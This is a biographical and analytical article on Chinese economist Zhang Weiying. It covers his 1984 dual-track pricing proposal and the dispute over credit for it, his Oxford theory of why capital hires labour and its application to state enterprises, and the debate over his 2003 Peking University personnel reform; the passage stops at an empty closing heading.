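# Zhang Weiying: from the 1984 dual-track price proposal to Peking University market liberal

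## Northwest University and the proposal for two prices, 1978–1990

Zhang Weiying (张维迎, born 1959) is a Chinese economist at Peking University and one of the country's best-known market liberals, who favour private ownership, free prices and a narrowly limited role for government in the economy. He made his name in 1984, as a graduate student of 24, when he proposed letting market prices grow alongside state-fixed prices. China ran much of its industry on a similar system for the rest of the decade. Zhang later wrote an Oxford doctorate on why owners of capital run firms, helped found an economics centre at Peking University and led the university's Guanghua School of Management. He also became a public opponent of industrial policy, or state support for chosen industries through subsidies, credit, tax relief or restricted entry.

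Sinification's *The Industrial Policy Debate of 2016* ranks Zhang and Fan Gang as the most prominent representatives of a neoliberal economics now at odds with Chinese policy, but adds that Zhang was for many years reputed to be one of the most influential economists in China. Li Chunli, Xu Hao and colleagues (2018), in *聚焦张维迎* ("Focus on Zhang Weiying"), treat him as constantly controversial, largely because he trusts markets while mainstream opinion in China stresses the leading role of government. The oldest controversy is over credit for the dual-track price proposal, which he wrote about before he had a job.

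### How planned prices worked

In the economy Zhang grew up in, officials decided what a factory made, who received it and what the recipient paid. The state fixed a "plan price" for goods delivered under a compulsory production quota. Officials rarely changed these prices, which were low for farm products, energy, raw materials and transport, and high for manufactured goods. Li Bingkun (李炳坤, 1993), in *继续深入进行价格改革的几点思考* ("Some Thoughts on Continuing Price Reform"), describes the first years of reform largely as an effort to correct this imbalance.

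A price fixed too low causes a shortage because it raises demand and discourages production. When coal was too cheap, for example, factories wanted more of it, while mines earned almost nothing by digging another tonne and could lose money on it. In a market, the price would have risen until some buyers gave up and some mines expanded. Under the plan it stayed fixed, so officials had to ration coal, and factory managers who expected to receive less than they asked for had good reason to ask for too much and hoard what they got. The state also kept down the prices of daily necessities in shops and paid the difference, and by 1984 subsidies took more than a fifth of its budget.

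Change began in the countryside. In 1979, according to Li Bingkun, the State Council raised the prices it paid for 18 major farm products by 24.8% on average. For grain, it raised the quota price by 20% and added a further 50% for whatever a farmer sold beyond the quota. The state still set both prices, but farmers now had one price for quota grain and a higher one for the rest.

### A student and an essay on money

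Zhang came from a peasant family in Wubu County, in northern Shaanxi. He finished high school in 1975 and worked for two years in his village's collective brigade. He then passed the first university entrance examination held after the Cultural Revolution and entered Northwest University in Xi'an early in 1978. He earned his bachelor's degree there in 1982 and his master's in 1984. His parents had no schooling, which he has described as a kind of luck because they never interfered with the ideas he brought home.

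As a graduate student, Zhang published an essay in *China Youth Daily* called "A Justification for Money" (为钱正名), which defended profit-making. The China Story's profile *Zhang Weiying 张维迎* dates it to 1984 and gives his age as 23, but he turned 24 in October 1983. The better date is 1983, which fits both his age and that year's campaign against "spiritual pollution", a label some in the Party applied even to the theory of a commodity economy. Critics attacked the essay so strongly that Zhang risked finishing his course without a degree. The political climate then changed quickly. The older economist Mao Yushi, who later pioneered microfinance in China, defended him and helped him with his career after graduation.

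### The 1984 proposal

The title of Zhang's key paper nearly summarises it: "以价格体制的改革为中心，带动整个经济体制的改革" ("Take reform of the price system as the centre and let it pull along reform of the whole economic system"). By his account, he finished the paper in April 1984, and a research centre under the State Council printed it that June in an internal series of expert proposals, so its first readers were officials rather than the public.

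Zhang's diagnosis is available in English in a companion piece, *On the Line of Thought in Price Reform* (Zhang 1989). It describes the old system as "an integral entity", no part of which makes sense without the others, with the price system as its "nerve center". The Chinese title uses the word *tizhi* (体制), which refers to the arrangement for setting prices, as distinct from the prices themselves. If a government corrected every price but kept the arrangement, the prices would be wrong again in a few years. Giving factory managers more freedom first would not help much either, because managers who chase profit at distorted prices will expand production of the wrong goods.

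The steps he proposed followed the example of the farms. Officials would keep the old prices and manage them as before, while buyers and sellers would set new prices, under new rules, for output outside the plan. As trade at the new prices grew, it would replace trade at the old ones, leading to an economy in which supply and demand determined prices. This system, in which the same good has a plan price for the quota and a market price for everything beyond it, became known as dual-track pricing.

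A hypothetical steel plant shows why this could work. It makes 110 tonnes, selling its quota of 100 at the plan price of 600 yuan a tonne and the other ten at the market price of 1,000. If one more tonne would cost 800 yuan to make, the plant would gain 200 yuan by selling it at the market price, but would lose 200 at the plan price. The plan price still applies to the quota, but it no longer affects the decision to produce more. Customers also have a reason to economise, because they may get their allotted steel for 600 yuan a tonne but pay 1,000 for any beyond it.

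The quota takes up 91% of the plant's output at 110 tonnes. If output grows to 200 tonnes and the quota stays the same, it takes up 50%. This fall in the plan's share of output is the only reduction in the plan that matters to the proposal.

A flaw in this system is that anyone who can buy a tonne at the quota price of 600 yuan and sell it at 1,000 gains 400 yuan without producing anything.

Li Yining (厉以宁), in *中国经济改革的理论与实践* ("The Theory and Practice of Chinese Economic Reform"), called price-led reform wrong in theory and inadvisable in practice. His target was the economist Wu Jinglian, whom he took as its leading advocate, but the argument also bears on Zhang's title. Li Yining held that free prices work only where markets are fairly complete, information travels and firms answer for their own losses, and that China met none of these conditions. He wanted to reform ownership first, by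 turning firms into shareholding companies, and free prices last. The objection is serious because a manager whose losses the state will cover may not care much what steel costs. The two-price scheme partly meets it, since the scheme requires only that managers care about the gain on additional output.

### Moganshan

The proposal was discussed at the Moganshan conference, a meeting of young and middle-aged economists held in Deqing County, Zhejiang, on 3–10 September 1984. The organisers had advertised in the press for papers and promised to ignore the writers' rank, degrees and connections. They received more than 1,300 papers and chose 124 participants. Officials and journalists brought the total attendance to more than 180. The plan drawn up in Beijing had no group on prices, but the organisers added one at Moganshan and put it first.

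The price group debated whether officials should reset prices or stop setting them, options then called "adjust" and "release". Tian Yuan, from the State Council's Price Research Center, argued for adjusting. Zhou Xiaochuan and Lou Jiwei, both later prominent in Chinese finance, wanted officials to recalculate prices in small, quick steps. Zhang argued for releasing prices. Hua Sheng, He Jiacheng and other graduate students from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued for doing both.

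Adjusting prices looked safe because officials would keep control, and a factory that relied on cheap coal would have warning before the price rose. But officials would have to calculate the right price of coal, which depended on the right prices of steel, rail freight and several thousand other things, and repeat the calculation whenever conditions changed. Releasing prices would remove the need for this calculation, but it would expose every firm and household that depended on a low price, all at once if officials released prices all at once. A mixture of the two had a practical advantage besides being a compromise. Once some steel traded freely, officials could use its market price as a target when adjusting the plan price.

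Xu Jing'an, a deputy secretary-general of the conference, wrote the report submitted afterwards, "Two Approaches to Price Reform". He presented the two routes as compatible, proposing that officials first release whatever prices they could release, first adjust whatever they could adjust, and use each method to support the other. *平衡三大关系 改革再闯关*, a thirtieth-anniversary newspaper report by Gu Xin (顾鑫, 2014), recounts Hua Sheng's recollection that this combined approach was the first of the conference's seven topics that the leadership took up.

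Premier Zhao Ziyang was already considering price reform when the economists met on the mountain, so the meeting's influence is easy to overstate. In late August a Hungarian deputy prime minister had told his Chinese hosts that Hungary's worst mistake was failing to reform prices while growth was fast, and Zhao took up the point. On 9 September, with the economists still in session, he put price reform at the head of a report to the Politburo's Standing Committee. In October the Party's Central Committee declared that reform of the price system was the key to the success or failure of economic reform as a whole. In January 1985 Beijing Review (1985) published a speech in which Vice-Premier Tian Jiyun set out the reasons, plans and conditions for price reform and stressed the role of leadership in making it succeed.

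### Who thought of it

Tsinghua University's *张维迎*, a short biography, states that Zhang was the first economist in China to propose and systematically argue for dual-track price reform. The China Story reports this as Zhang's own claim. Hua Sheng rejects it and attributed the system to "collective wisdom". He and several allies answered Zhang publicly, under a headline that accused him of lying.

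The parties are claiming slightly different things, which is part of the trouble. If dual-track pricing means a deliberate plan to let a second, free price grow until it replaces the first, Zhang has a strong case, because a text from spring 1984 predates the Moganshan conference by months. His Peking University curriculum vitae, *张维迎*, adds support by recording that the draft of another article, "Economic System Reform and Prices", won a national prize for young and middle-aged economists in 1984. If the term means the mixture of adjusting and releasing prices that reached the leadership, the claim belongs to Hua Sheng's group, and the accounts of the conference list Zhang separately, as the spokesman for release.

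No economist invented the coexistence of two prices. Li Bingkun dates its beginnings to 1979–1984, when buyers and sellers were already negotiating prices for some farm and industrial goods outside the compulsory plan. In May 1984 the State Council gave the practice a legal basis in industry by allowing state-owned enterprises to sell output beyond the quota at up to 20% above or below the state price. This was a month after Zhang says he finished his paper and four months before the Moganshan conference.

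The broader idea in Zhang's title, that price reform is the key to everything else, also predated his paper. Fan Shitao (范世涛, 2024), in *价格体系的改革是整个经济体制改革成败的关键*, traces it to 1981, when Xue Muqiao, a senior Chinese economist, and the West German adviser Armin Gutowski agreed on it. Xue then spent years pressing it on the leadership.

The statement that Zhang was the first to propose dual-track pricing should therefore be treated as a claim. The documents support a narrower conclusion, that he proposed it early and systematically and saw a strategy in what many officials regarded as an irregularity. That was still impressive for a student in Xi'an. The committee of the China Economic Theory Innovation Award seems to have taken a similar view in 2011. Zhang's curriculum vitae lists the prize as his, for pioneering research on dual-track price reform, but he shared it with Hua Sheng's research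 group and with Tian Yuan, who had led the argument for adjusting prices.

### What the two prices did

The 20% band could prevent extra production. Under it, the hypothetical plant could have charged at most 720 yuan for its extra tonne, so it would not have made one that cost 800 yuan to produce. In January 1985 the government removed the limit, and in March it formally ended price control over producer goods outside the plan. Zhao also told the supply administration to hold the size of the central plan constant, and from then on most growth happened outside it.

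Gu reports a calculation by Zhou Qiren, an economist who was also at Moganshan, that by the spring of 1993 supply and demand set the price for 95% of retail sales, 90% of farm purchases and 85% of sales of producer goods. These figures follow a second push in 1992, when the government freed 648 prices for producer goods and transport, and grain prices in 844 counties and cities, so they don't show how much of the shift to market prices came from the dual-track system alone.

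The gap between the prices made some people rich. Brokers with a knack for finding cheap goods were nicknamed *daoye* (倒爷), roughly "lord of the resale". The public hated the officials, and people close to officials, who bought goods at the plan price and sold them through the back door at the market price. This was *guandao* (官倒), official profiteering, and The China Story lists it among the believed causes of the discontent that ended in the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Zhang said years later that winning officials over to reform had meant accepting corruption. That is defensible as economics, because the 400 yuan on a quota tonne gave an official a stake in the existence of a market, but it assumes that officials would not have accepted reform for a smaller gain.

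By 1988 Deng Xiaoping wanted to end the two-track system, and the government prepared to raise most prices quickly. The economy was already overheating, with industrial output up more than 17% and retail prices up 7.3% in 1987. The news leaked before the reform began. People rushed to the shops to spend their savings, inflation got worse, and the leadership shelved the plan. Li Gonghao (李功豪), writing during the retrenchment that followed, described widespread disorder in prices, worst in producer goods, and an official aim of bringing retail inflation back below 10% over three years. In November 1989 the Central Committee resolved to merge the two tracks gradually.

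### Three readings

Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland gave the most favourable account in their 2000 article "Reform without Losers". In the example, customers with a right to 100 tonnes at 600 yuan hold a benefit worth 40,000 yuan. Freeing all prices at once would transfer that sum to the plant, and the customers would fight it. Dual-track pricing lets them keep it. Only trade beyond the quota changes, and nobody makes those trades unless both sides gain. Some people end up better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Lau, Qian and Roland add that resale of quota goods need not undo this, since a customer who resells a cheap tonne passes it to someone who values it more and keeps the difference in price.

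That last step is questionable. The argument requires the state to enforce the old deliveries and the benefit to stay with whoever held it under the plan. When an official diverts the tonne, he keeps the 400 yuan, and the workshop that was waiting for its steel gets nothing and is worse off. *Guandao* therefore violated the conditions on which the favourable account depends, and the more common it was, the weaker that account becomes. *關鍵歷史轉折點與初始制度差異* (2019), a comparison of the Chinese and Soviet transitions, examines why devices like dual pricing worked in China but could not do the same in Soviet reform. This difference suggests that dual pricing was not enough by itself.

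Harsher critics said the two tracks put off real reform. Some in the reform camp complained that two prices had appeared naturally in the early years, and that the leadership formally adopted them at the end of 1984, calling them transitional, to avoid reforming prices at all. Jeffrey Sachs, Wing Thye Woo and Yang Xiaokai made the broadest version of the charge in *经济改革和宪政转轨* ("Economic Reform and Constitutional Transition"). They see transition as above all a change of constitutional rules, with freeing prices only one part of it. They argue that dual-track pricing bought off the people with privileges, which made the change smooth but left them in place, and they judge the long-run harm far greater than the short-run benefit. That harm is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened if China had freed its prices all at once. The panic of 1988, set off by just a leaked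 plan, at least suggests that the short-run benefit was large.

Isabella Weber, in *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), agrees with neither camp about the system's purpose. In her reading, it did more than ease the way out of planning: the state kept control of the most essential goods, let markets grow at the margins, and then took part in those markets as a buyer, seller and stabiliser of prices, a practice she connects with much older Chinese statecraft. Zhao's order to hold the plan constant fits her account well, but it also fits the 1984 proposal, under which the plan would stay the same size while everything else outgrew it, so the order alone is not enough to choose between them. Unlike the state in Weber's account, Zhang wanted the market price to replace the planned one and officials to withdraw. He later came to regard dual pricing as merely a technique.

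### The reform institute

After finishing his degree, Zhang moved to Beijing in 1984 to join the Economic System Reform Institute, the research arm of the State Commission for Restructuring the Economic System, where he stayed until 1990. In 1985 he published a theoretical article on the functions of prices in *Social Sciences in China*, and with Li Jiange he proposed devaluing the renminbi and opening a market in which holders of foreign currency could trade it. The proposal applied the idea of a market rate alongside an official one to the exchange rate. He also led a study of trade and currency policy for the five-year plan that was to begin in 1986. He wrote a series of papers with Song Guoqing on money, growth and macroeconomic control, and in 1988 he and Cheng Xiaonong wrote about what China might learn from Japanese government and finance.

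Zhang also wrote about entrepreneurs, beginning with an essay in 1984. At the institute he wrote about entrepreneurs and ownership in 1986 and about shareholding in 1987, and in 1989 he and Sheng Bin published a book whose title calls the entrepreneur the king of economic growth. Free prices give someone a reason to produce more, but they don't determine who that is, or whether an official's appointee will do the job as well as an owner. Zhang left for Oxford in 1990.

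## Oxford and the theory of why capital hires labour, 1984–1999

In 1984, the year of his price proposal, Zhang published an essay in the magazine *Dushu* called "The Times Need Entrepreneurs with an Innovative Spirit" (时代需要具有创新精神的企业家). He argued that no economy stays lively without successful entrepreneurs, but did not say where a socialist country would find them. Li Chunli and colleagues report that the essay attracted wide attention.

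By the mid-1980s, Chinese economists almost all agreed that reform needed entrepreneurs, but most thought ownership was irrelevant. They believed fair competition and enough freedom to run the factory would turn a manager into an entrepreneur. Some cited Japan, where managers seemed to have flourished because owners no longer mattered. Zhang, by then at the reform institute in Beijing, argued the opposite in two 1986 papers, one of them in the *People's Daily*. He wrote that entrepreneurs were the product of a particular property relation and that there could be no real entrepreneurs without real owners. He has since admitted that he had no theory at the time to refute the common view.

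### The question he took to Oxford

Zhang first looked systematically at the modern literature on the firm during a visit to Oxford in 1987. This literature included principal–agent theory, which covers relationships in which one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose effort or knowledge the principal cannot fully observe. Economists use the theory to work out what contract will lead a self-interested agent to act in the principal's interest.

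Zhang noticed that the theory took the principal for granted. In most firms the principal is whoever supplies the capital, but he could not find a satisfactory explanation of why owners of capital hire workers when workers could in principle borrow capital and appoint their own boss. He thought the question was pressing for countries leaving central planning. Yugoslavia's worker-managed economy had performed badly, but other socialist governments might still choose worker management because it was the most ideologically acceptable option.

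Zhang returned to Oxford in September 1990 to study under James Mirrlees, a founder of principal–agent theory and later a Nobel laureate, and Donald Hay, a specialist in industrial organisation. His curriculum vitae records a World Bank scholarship, an MPhil at New College in 1992 and a DPhil at Nuffield College in 1994. A first draft of his doctoral thesis served as his MPhil thesis and won the university's George Webb Medley Prize in 1992. He titled the finished thesis *Entrepreneurial ability, personal wealth and the assignment of principalship* (1994), and a Chinese edition followed in 1995.

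### Who should bear the loss

Zhang divides the work of a firm into two activities. "Marketing", in his unusually broad sense, means working out what is worth making and how to make it, which includes spotting opportunities and forecasting demand. "Producing" means carrying out those decisions with a known technology. He assumes that people differ in marketing ability, wealth and willingness to take risks, but are equally good at producing. People who are good at marketing and people who are not therefore both gain by working together, which in his theory is why firms exist.

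Once they share the proceeds, however, each can slack at the others' expense. The remedy depends on who holds the residual claim, which is the right to whatever is left of a firm's income after all fixed payments, with the risk that nothing is left. In a hypothetical firm that makes coats, anyone can see whether the tailor is sewing, but nobody can see whether the person choosing next winter's coats has thought hard about it. Nor can anyone tell from one bad season whether he was lazy or unlucky. It makes sense to pay the tailor a wage and check his work, and to leave the residual to the person who chooses the coats. He then loses money when he chooses badly, and he has a reason to watch the tailor.

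The drawback of this arrangement is that a tailor on a fixed wage has little reason to work hard when nobody is watching. Zhang uses his model to weigh this loss against the gain from making the decision-maker responsible, and concludes that the gain is larger. Chen Kejian, who reviewed the Chinese edition in *資本與僱傭勞動* ("Capital and Hiring Labour", 1999), drew the practical lesson that letting workers choose managers and divide the profits was not the best direction for reform.

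### Why wealth counts

This explains why the person who makes the decisions should be the boss, but not why the boss should be rich. One existing theory held that owners of capital receive authority as compensation because their capital is hard to withdraw from a firm, while workers can leave. Zhang replied that capital also takes the form of money, and that there is no reason to think money is less mobile than labour.

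In his own explanation, outsiders can observe a person's wealth but not his ability, which only he knows. This matters when, for example, a project costs 100 and returns 150 with probability p, and otherwise nothing. An able founder has a high p. Whoever starts the project gives up a wage of 10, and loans carry no interest.

A founder with no wealth borrows the whole 100. If he succeeds, he repays the loan and keeps 50. If he fails, limited liability leaves the loss with the lender. He expects to gain 50p, so he prefers the project to the wage whenever p exceeds 0.2. A founder who spends his own 100 expects to gain 150p − 100, which beats the wage only if p exceeds 110/150, or about 0.73. That is also the efficient threshold, since the project costs 110 in capital and forgone wages and returns 150p on average.

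If p is 0.3, the founder without wealth goes ahead because he expects 15, which is 5 more than his wage. The lender gets back only 30 on average and loses 70, so together they are 65 worse off. With 50 of his own in the project, the same founder would start only if p exceeded 0.6. Wealth beyond 100 makes no further difference, because he already bears the entire loss. In general, according to the thesis abstract, the minimum ability at which someone chooses to become an entrepreneur rises with his personal wealth, up to a certain level.

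Because wealth can be inherited, it does not prove talent by itself, but a person's willingness to risk it by starting a firm is informative about their ability. Zhang (2000), in *Why Are Entrepreneurs Liquidity-Constrained?*, applied this to credit, arguing that lenders treat a founder's low wealth as a sign of low ability and a high risk of default. He concluded that difficulty in borrowing may be socially desirable because it keeps unqualified people from starting firms.

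The example is exaggerated because it assumes interest-free loans. Suppose that potential founders' chances of success, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To break even on founders without wealth, a lender would have to ask for about 131 back on each loan of 100. Those founders would then start only if p exceeded about 0.53. Interest therefore removes some of the bad projects, but the threshold is still well below 0.73.

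*The Origin of the Capitalist Firm* (Zhang 2018), an English edition of the theory, keeps the same order. It uses a model of hidden action to explain who receives the residual, then a model of hidden information to explain why capitalists have priority in running firms or choosing who runs them. The second model assumes that wealth can be freely observed, that ability cannot, and that a failed borrower cannot repay more than he has. It also assumes that people know their own ability, which seems to me the most doubtful of the four assumptions.

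Risking one's own money deters people who know their p is low, but not those who overestimate it. A rich man who wrongly believes that his p is 0.9 will put in his own 100 as readily as one who is right. The problem is worse if entrepreneurs are above all people of imagination, as Zhang later believed, because it is hard to put a probability on a new idea.

Some evidence from Norway is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it. VoxEU's *Does lack of liquidity impair entrepreneurs?* reports that start-ups' operating return on assets rises by about 8 percentage points between the 10th and the 75th percentile of founders' wealth. Zhang's model predicts such a rise because wealthier people hold themselves to a higher standard of ability before starting a firm. The article instead attributes the rise to poorer founders being unable to raise enough money to reach an efficient size. The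 two explanations have opposite policy implications, since easier credit would help if the poorer founders are able but do harm if they are not.

### Ability without money

A rule that favours the rich will turn away some able people. In the example, lenders might refuse a penniless founder with a p of 0.9 while an owner with a p of 0.75 goes ahead. Zhang's answer is the joint-stock company. People with both ability and wealth become entrepreneurs, and people with neither become workers. Those with wealth but little ability become capitalists, who hire able people without wealth as managers and share the risk with them. In his view, shareholders are useful mainly for choosing good managers and only secondarily for supervising them. He could also answer the argument from Japan by accepting that salaried managers could run a company well but arguing that somebody with money at stake had to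 select them.

Each group's bargaining power depends on how ability and wealth are distributed. If more people are rich but not able, capitalists compete harder for managers, and managers gain. Capital's advantage also shrinks as other signs of ability appear. Zhang's example is education, which helps some holders of business degrees become managers without being rich. If everyone could see everyone else's ability, capital would lose its advantage over labour.

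### State-owned enterprises

Zhang returned to China in 1994 and began applying the theory to state-owned enterprises, where officials choose the managers. He collected the resulting papers in a 1999 book, *The Theory of the Firm and Chinese Enterprise Reform* (企业理论与中国企业改革).

Zhang thought reform had motivated managers fairly well. As Chen explains the argument, firms bargained with the authorities over how much they could decide and how much profit they could keep, and firms had the advantage because they could manipulate the accounts. Managers who kept part of the profit had more reason to work and to supervise others. But bonuses and profit-sharing reward short-run results. For example, a manager can raise this year's profit by neglecting repairs that his successor will then have to make.

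Choosing managers was the harder problem. Suppose an official can give the project in the example to a stranger with a p of 0.9 or to a friend with a p of 0.4. Choosing the friend costs the state 75 on average but the official nothing, and the friend will owe him a favour. An owner who made the same choice would lose the 75 himself. Zhang argued that officials appoint managers without bearing the financial risk, so they value the benefits of control and have no real incentive to find the best person. He concluded that only privatisation could solve the problem, by creating real owners.

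Officials arguably do bear some loss if their superiors promote them according to how well their firms perform. This weakens Zhang's premise, though perhaps not by much, because the superiors aren't risking their own money either. Chen traces the problem to this long chain of agents between the public, which nominally owns the firm, and the people who run it.

In the 1990s the government planned to turn state assets into shares held by state holding companies, which would appoint and supervise managers. Zhang objected that the holding companies would behave like the ministries they replaced. They would also take the residual back from the firm's insiders, undoing the progress on incentives. He proposed turning the state's stake into debt instead. The state would then receive fixed payments and save the cost of supervision, while private investors could take over the residual and choose the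 managers. As a first step, he suggested letting private and foreign firms buy into state-owned ones through mergers, joint ventures and shareholdings. He called this "a third party stepping in" (第三者插足), the usual Chinese phrase for an affair that disrupts a marriage.

### The critics

In May 1995 the journal *China Book Review* (中国书评) published three reviews of the Chinese edition together with a reply by Zhang. Li Chunli and colleagues summarise two of the criticisms. The economist Wang Dingding objected that the theory rested on Nash equilibrium and Nash bargaining, when game theorists had already accepted that Nash bargaining explains social contracts poorly. Nash bargaining predicts how two parties will divide a gain, given what each would have without an agreement. The objection has some force, because Zhang's theory starts from an existing distribution of wealth. It can explain why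 the rich get authority under that distribution, but not why people would accept the distribution.

Zhang Shuguang's criticism was more practical. He thought Zhang Weiying had concentrated on changing ownership and neglected adjusting contracts. He also regarded state-owned enterprises' debts and social security obligations as sides of the same problem that had to be solved together. Those debts are a difficulty for the proposal to turn state shares into debt, because a firm that already struggles to repay its loans would owe even more.

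Zhang Weiying responded that he was thinking as a critic and would therefore differ from people looking for constructive solutions. This describes his role fairly but answers neither objection. A critic can reasonably decline to design a pension system, but if pensions and debts determine whether anyone will buy a firm, they bear on his claim that privatisation is the way out.

He later went further, writing in *The Logic of the Market* (市场的逻辑, 2010) that a market economy is incompatible with state ownership and that privatisation is unavoidable. The theory supports only the weaker claim that officials will tend to choose worse managers than owners would. The stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with his 1984 proposal, which relied on state-owned plants responding to market prices. He could reply that such plants respond to prices but still have the wrong people in charge, though that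 would make state ownership inefficient in a market economy, not impossible.

In the journal *Studies on Marxism* (马克思主义研究) in 2011, Gai Kaicheng accused Zhang of treating everything private as good and everything public as bad. Gai argued that Zhang's case for privatisation rests on equating public ownership with inefficiency, without a convincing theory or adequate data. The complaint about theory is unfair to the work of the 1990s, which explains how the inefficiency arises and credits state-owned enterprises with real progress on incentives. It applies much better to the claim of incompatibility. The complaint about data is harder to dismiss, because a model of how officials choose managers cannot show how much worse their choices are than private owners' would be, or how much a change of owner would improve them.

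## Posts and reforms at Peking University, 1994–2014

According to Li Chunli and colleagues, when Zhang returned from Oxford in 1994, he founded the China Center for Economic Research at Peking University with Justin Yifu Lin, Yi Gang, Hai Wen and other economists. He started there as an associate professor and became a full professor in 1995. He wrote many of his papers on state-owned enterprises at the center.

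According to his curriculum vitae, Zhang moved to the Guanghua School of Management, the university's business school, in 1997 and became its executive associate dean in 1999 and dean in 2006. He was also an assistant president of the university from 2002 until 2013, though some biographies give the end date as 2012. In this role he took on the reform for which many Chinese academics know him best.

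### Why the university wanted new rules

Teachers at Chinese universities could normally expect to stay until retirement. Peking University recruited mostly from its own graduates, and by 2003 it had filled most of its senior posts. According to Rui Yang's *Peking University's Personnel Reforms* (2010), the state gave the university an extra 1.8 billion yuan between 1999 and 2001. The university used the money to raise pay substantially, and after that no highly paid teacher wanted to leave. Its leaders needed to show results before they could ask for more money.

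Yang's longer study, *Enter the Dragon?* (2009), explains why they were worried. Tsinghua University, their neighbour and rival, had at least 200 more papers than Peking University in the Science Citation Index in 2001 and over 500 more in 2002. The index covers the sciences, so Tsinghua's lead doesn't measure the work of the humanities scholars who later led the opposition. Zhang estimated that about 20% of Peking University's academics produced 80% of its research.

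In January 2003 the university's senior managers agreed to end automatic lifetime employment, limit the number of teachers and stop departments from filling their posts with their own students. President Xu Zhihong headed the reform panel, and Zhang headed the group that wrote the plan. Tsinghua University's biography calls Zhang the plan's main designer. That is a fair description of his role in the rules, but the aims were not his alone. His group wrote nine drafts before the university published a version for comment in May.

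### The rules and his reasons

Zhang saw a university as a special kind of non-profit enterprise that creates and passes on knowledge. He thought its quality depended on choosing the right teachers and motivating them, much as he had treated the choice of manager as the central problem in his theory of the firm.

Under the May draft, the university would advertise posts openly and reserve half of its full professor vacancies for outsiders. Departments would stop hiring their own students straight after graduation. Zhang argued that a young teacher working beside his old supervisor belonged to a kind of academic family and was not really free to disagree. The ban would also stop professors from favouring students they already knew. However, a department would sometimes have to turn away the best candidate, at least until he had worked somewhere else.

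The most contentious rule was "up or out" (不升即走). New lecturers and associate professors would work on three-year contracts. Lecturers would have six years to win promotion, and associate professors would have nine in science and medicine or twelve in the humanities and social sciences. They could apply twice at each level, and anyone who failed the second time would leave a year later, even with time left on the contract. A lecturer who applied unsuccessfully after two years, the earliest allowed, and again a year later would be out after four. A historian who used all the time allowed at both levels could spend 18 years at the university without a permanent post.

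Zhang regarded those years as probation for a full professorship. He said six years was enough for most people with a new doctorate to show their ability, though a few needed longer and deserved an exception. In his view, both sides gained when an unsuitable teacher left, because the teacher could find more suitable work. The deadline also put pressure on the university, because if it kept promoting by seniority, its best young scholars would run out of time and leave.

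Full professors would have tenure until retirement, mainly because they choose new colleagues, and a professor who could lose his job to a better scholar has a reason to reject better scholars. The Chinese idiom for this is "Wu Dalang runs a shop" (武大郎开店), after a very short character in a classic novel who would hire only people shorter than himself. A full professor who failed the university's regular reviews three years in a row would still lose the post.

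Professors with secure jobs may still hire badly, out of friendship or indifference. Zhang therefore wanted the university to close departments that stayed weak for a long time, and to be able to dismiss even their tenured professors. Wang Lixin (王禮鑫, 2005), in *激勵與約束制度重建中的「改革徘徊」* ("Reform Adrift in the Rebuilding of Incentives and Constraints"), describes this as collective punishment for a team that might otherwise collude. A professor who helped to hire weak colleagues would put his own job at risk. A department could face closure if it fell out of the national top ten, or the top five in some fields. This measure is rather crude, because a department can drop in a ranking without getting any worse.

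Zhang thought that only scholars in the same field could judge a teacher's work, and that they should assess its quality instead of counting papers. A candidate for full professor would need at least five peer reports, including one to three from abroad. But he did not want professors to run the university, because he thought they were poor administrators and slow to make group decisions. He would have left money, new disciplines and the appointment of deans to the president, and courses, degrees and hiring to the professors.

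### The objections

The May draft started a national argument. Several presidents of other universities supported it. Its opponents were mainly young teachers, who had the most to lose, and humanities scholars at Peking University and among its alumni. Few of them defended the old system. Gan Yang, one of the sharpest critics, said the debate had always been about how to reform, not whether to.

Gan questioned whether the university could legally dismiss teachers for failing to win promotion. He pointed to Britain, where Parliament legislated in 1988 to let universities make professors redundant, and argued that China needed a similar law first. Zhang answered that the plan followed trial guidelines on public appointments that the Ministry of Personnel had issued in July 2002. Deng Feng, who supported him, added that reform always comes before the law, and that a reform consistent with the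 constitution is not illegal just because no statute provides for it. Deng's argument does not cover reforms that conflict with existing law, so Gan's case was strongest for long-serving teachers, whom labour law might already have protected.

Li Meng objected to the thinking behind the plan. He accused Zhang of treating Peking University as a backward state-owned enterprise and of applying market rules to scholarship, which has its own kind of competition. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said the new system would have no room for Cao Xueqin, the eighteenth-century novelist who worked quietly for ten years on *Dream of Red Mansions*.

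Zhang replied that he saw the university as a non-profit organisation with many stakeholders. His rules are a better defence, because customers judge the product in a market, whereas he wanted other scholars to judge it and thought students incapable of doing so. The deadlines are harder to defend. Cao would have had enough time for his novel in twelve years as an associate professor, but he would first have needed to produce other work in his six years as a lecturer.

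Many teachers suspected that the plan was a respectable way of cutting staff. Associate professors were generally regarded as permanent, and the plan put them on probation. According to Li Chunli and colleagues, Zhang replied that a university reform should be judged by whether it benefited society and the university, not by whether it benefited teachers. This defended the dismissals without denying them. Denial would have been difficult, since the May draft exposed a third of lecturers and a quarter of associate professors to dismissal, and these quotas applied however good the teachers were.

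Chen Ping (陈平, 2003), an economist at the China Center, thought 25% was too low in *关于北大教授聘任制改革的评论* ("Comments on the Reform of Professorial Appointments at Peking University"). He said that 80–90% of academics at America's top ten universities fail to get tenure. He reasoned that when only a few people have to leave, they suffer psychologically, but if many had to leave, other universities would compete for them.

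Such comparisons led critics to complain that Zhang was copying America. Gan warned that Chinese universities would become "dependent fiefdoms" of American ones if their teachers needed American doctorates and publications in English. Others doubted that the system could work in China, which had neither reliable academic evaluation nor a competitive market among universities. Zhang answered that a world-class university has to compete internationally, and that China would gain recognition more easily under rules the world already accepted than under its own. His argument is persuasive for physics but much less so for Chinese literature, where many of the best judges are in China.

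The last objection was that Zhang had started with the wrong reform. Yuan Zuwang considered the dominance of official rank the worst problem in Chinese universities, and wanted to reform administration first. Wang Lixin similarly used incentive theory to argue that changing the rules for teachers alone would achieve little, because authority ran from the government through university managers and administrators to teachers. Zhang thought better teachers were the most urgent need and that personnel reform would lead to administrative reform.

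Zhang had said much the same about prices in 1984, but that proposal left the old quotas in place, whereas the May draft applied to teachers already in their posts. Chen Ping suggested something closer to the 1984 approach. He thought it would be easier to create new units inside the university and let them compete with the old ones, which he called "dual-track competition".

### From the draft to practice

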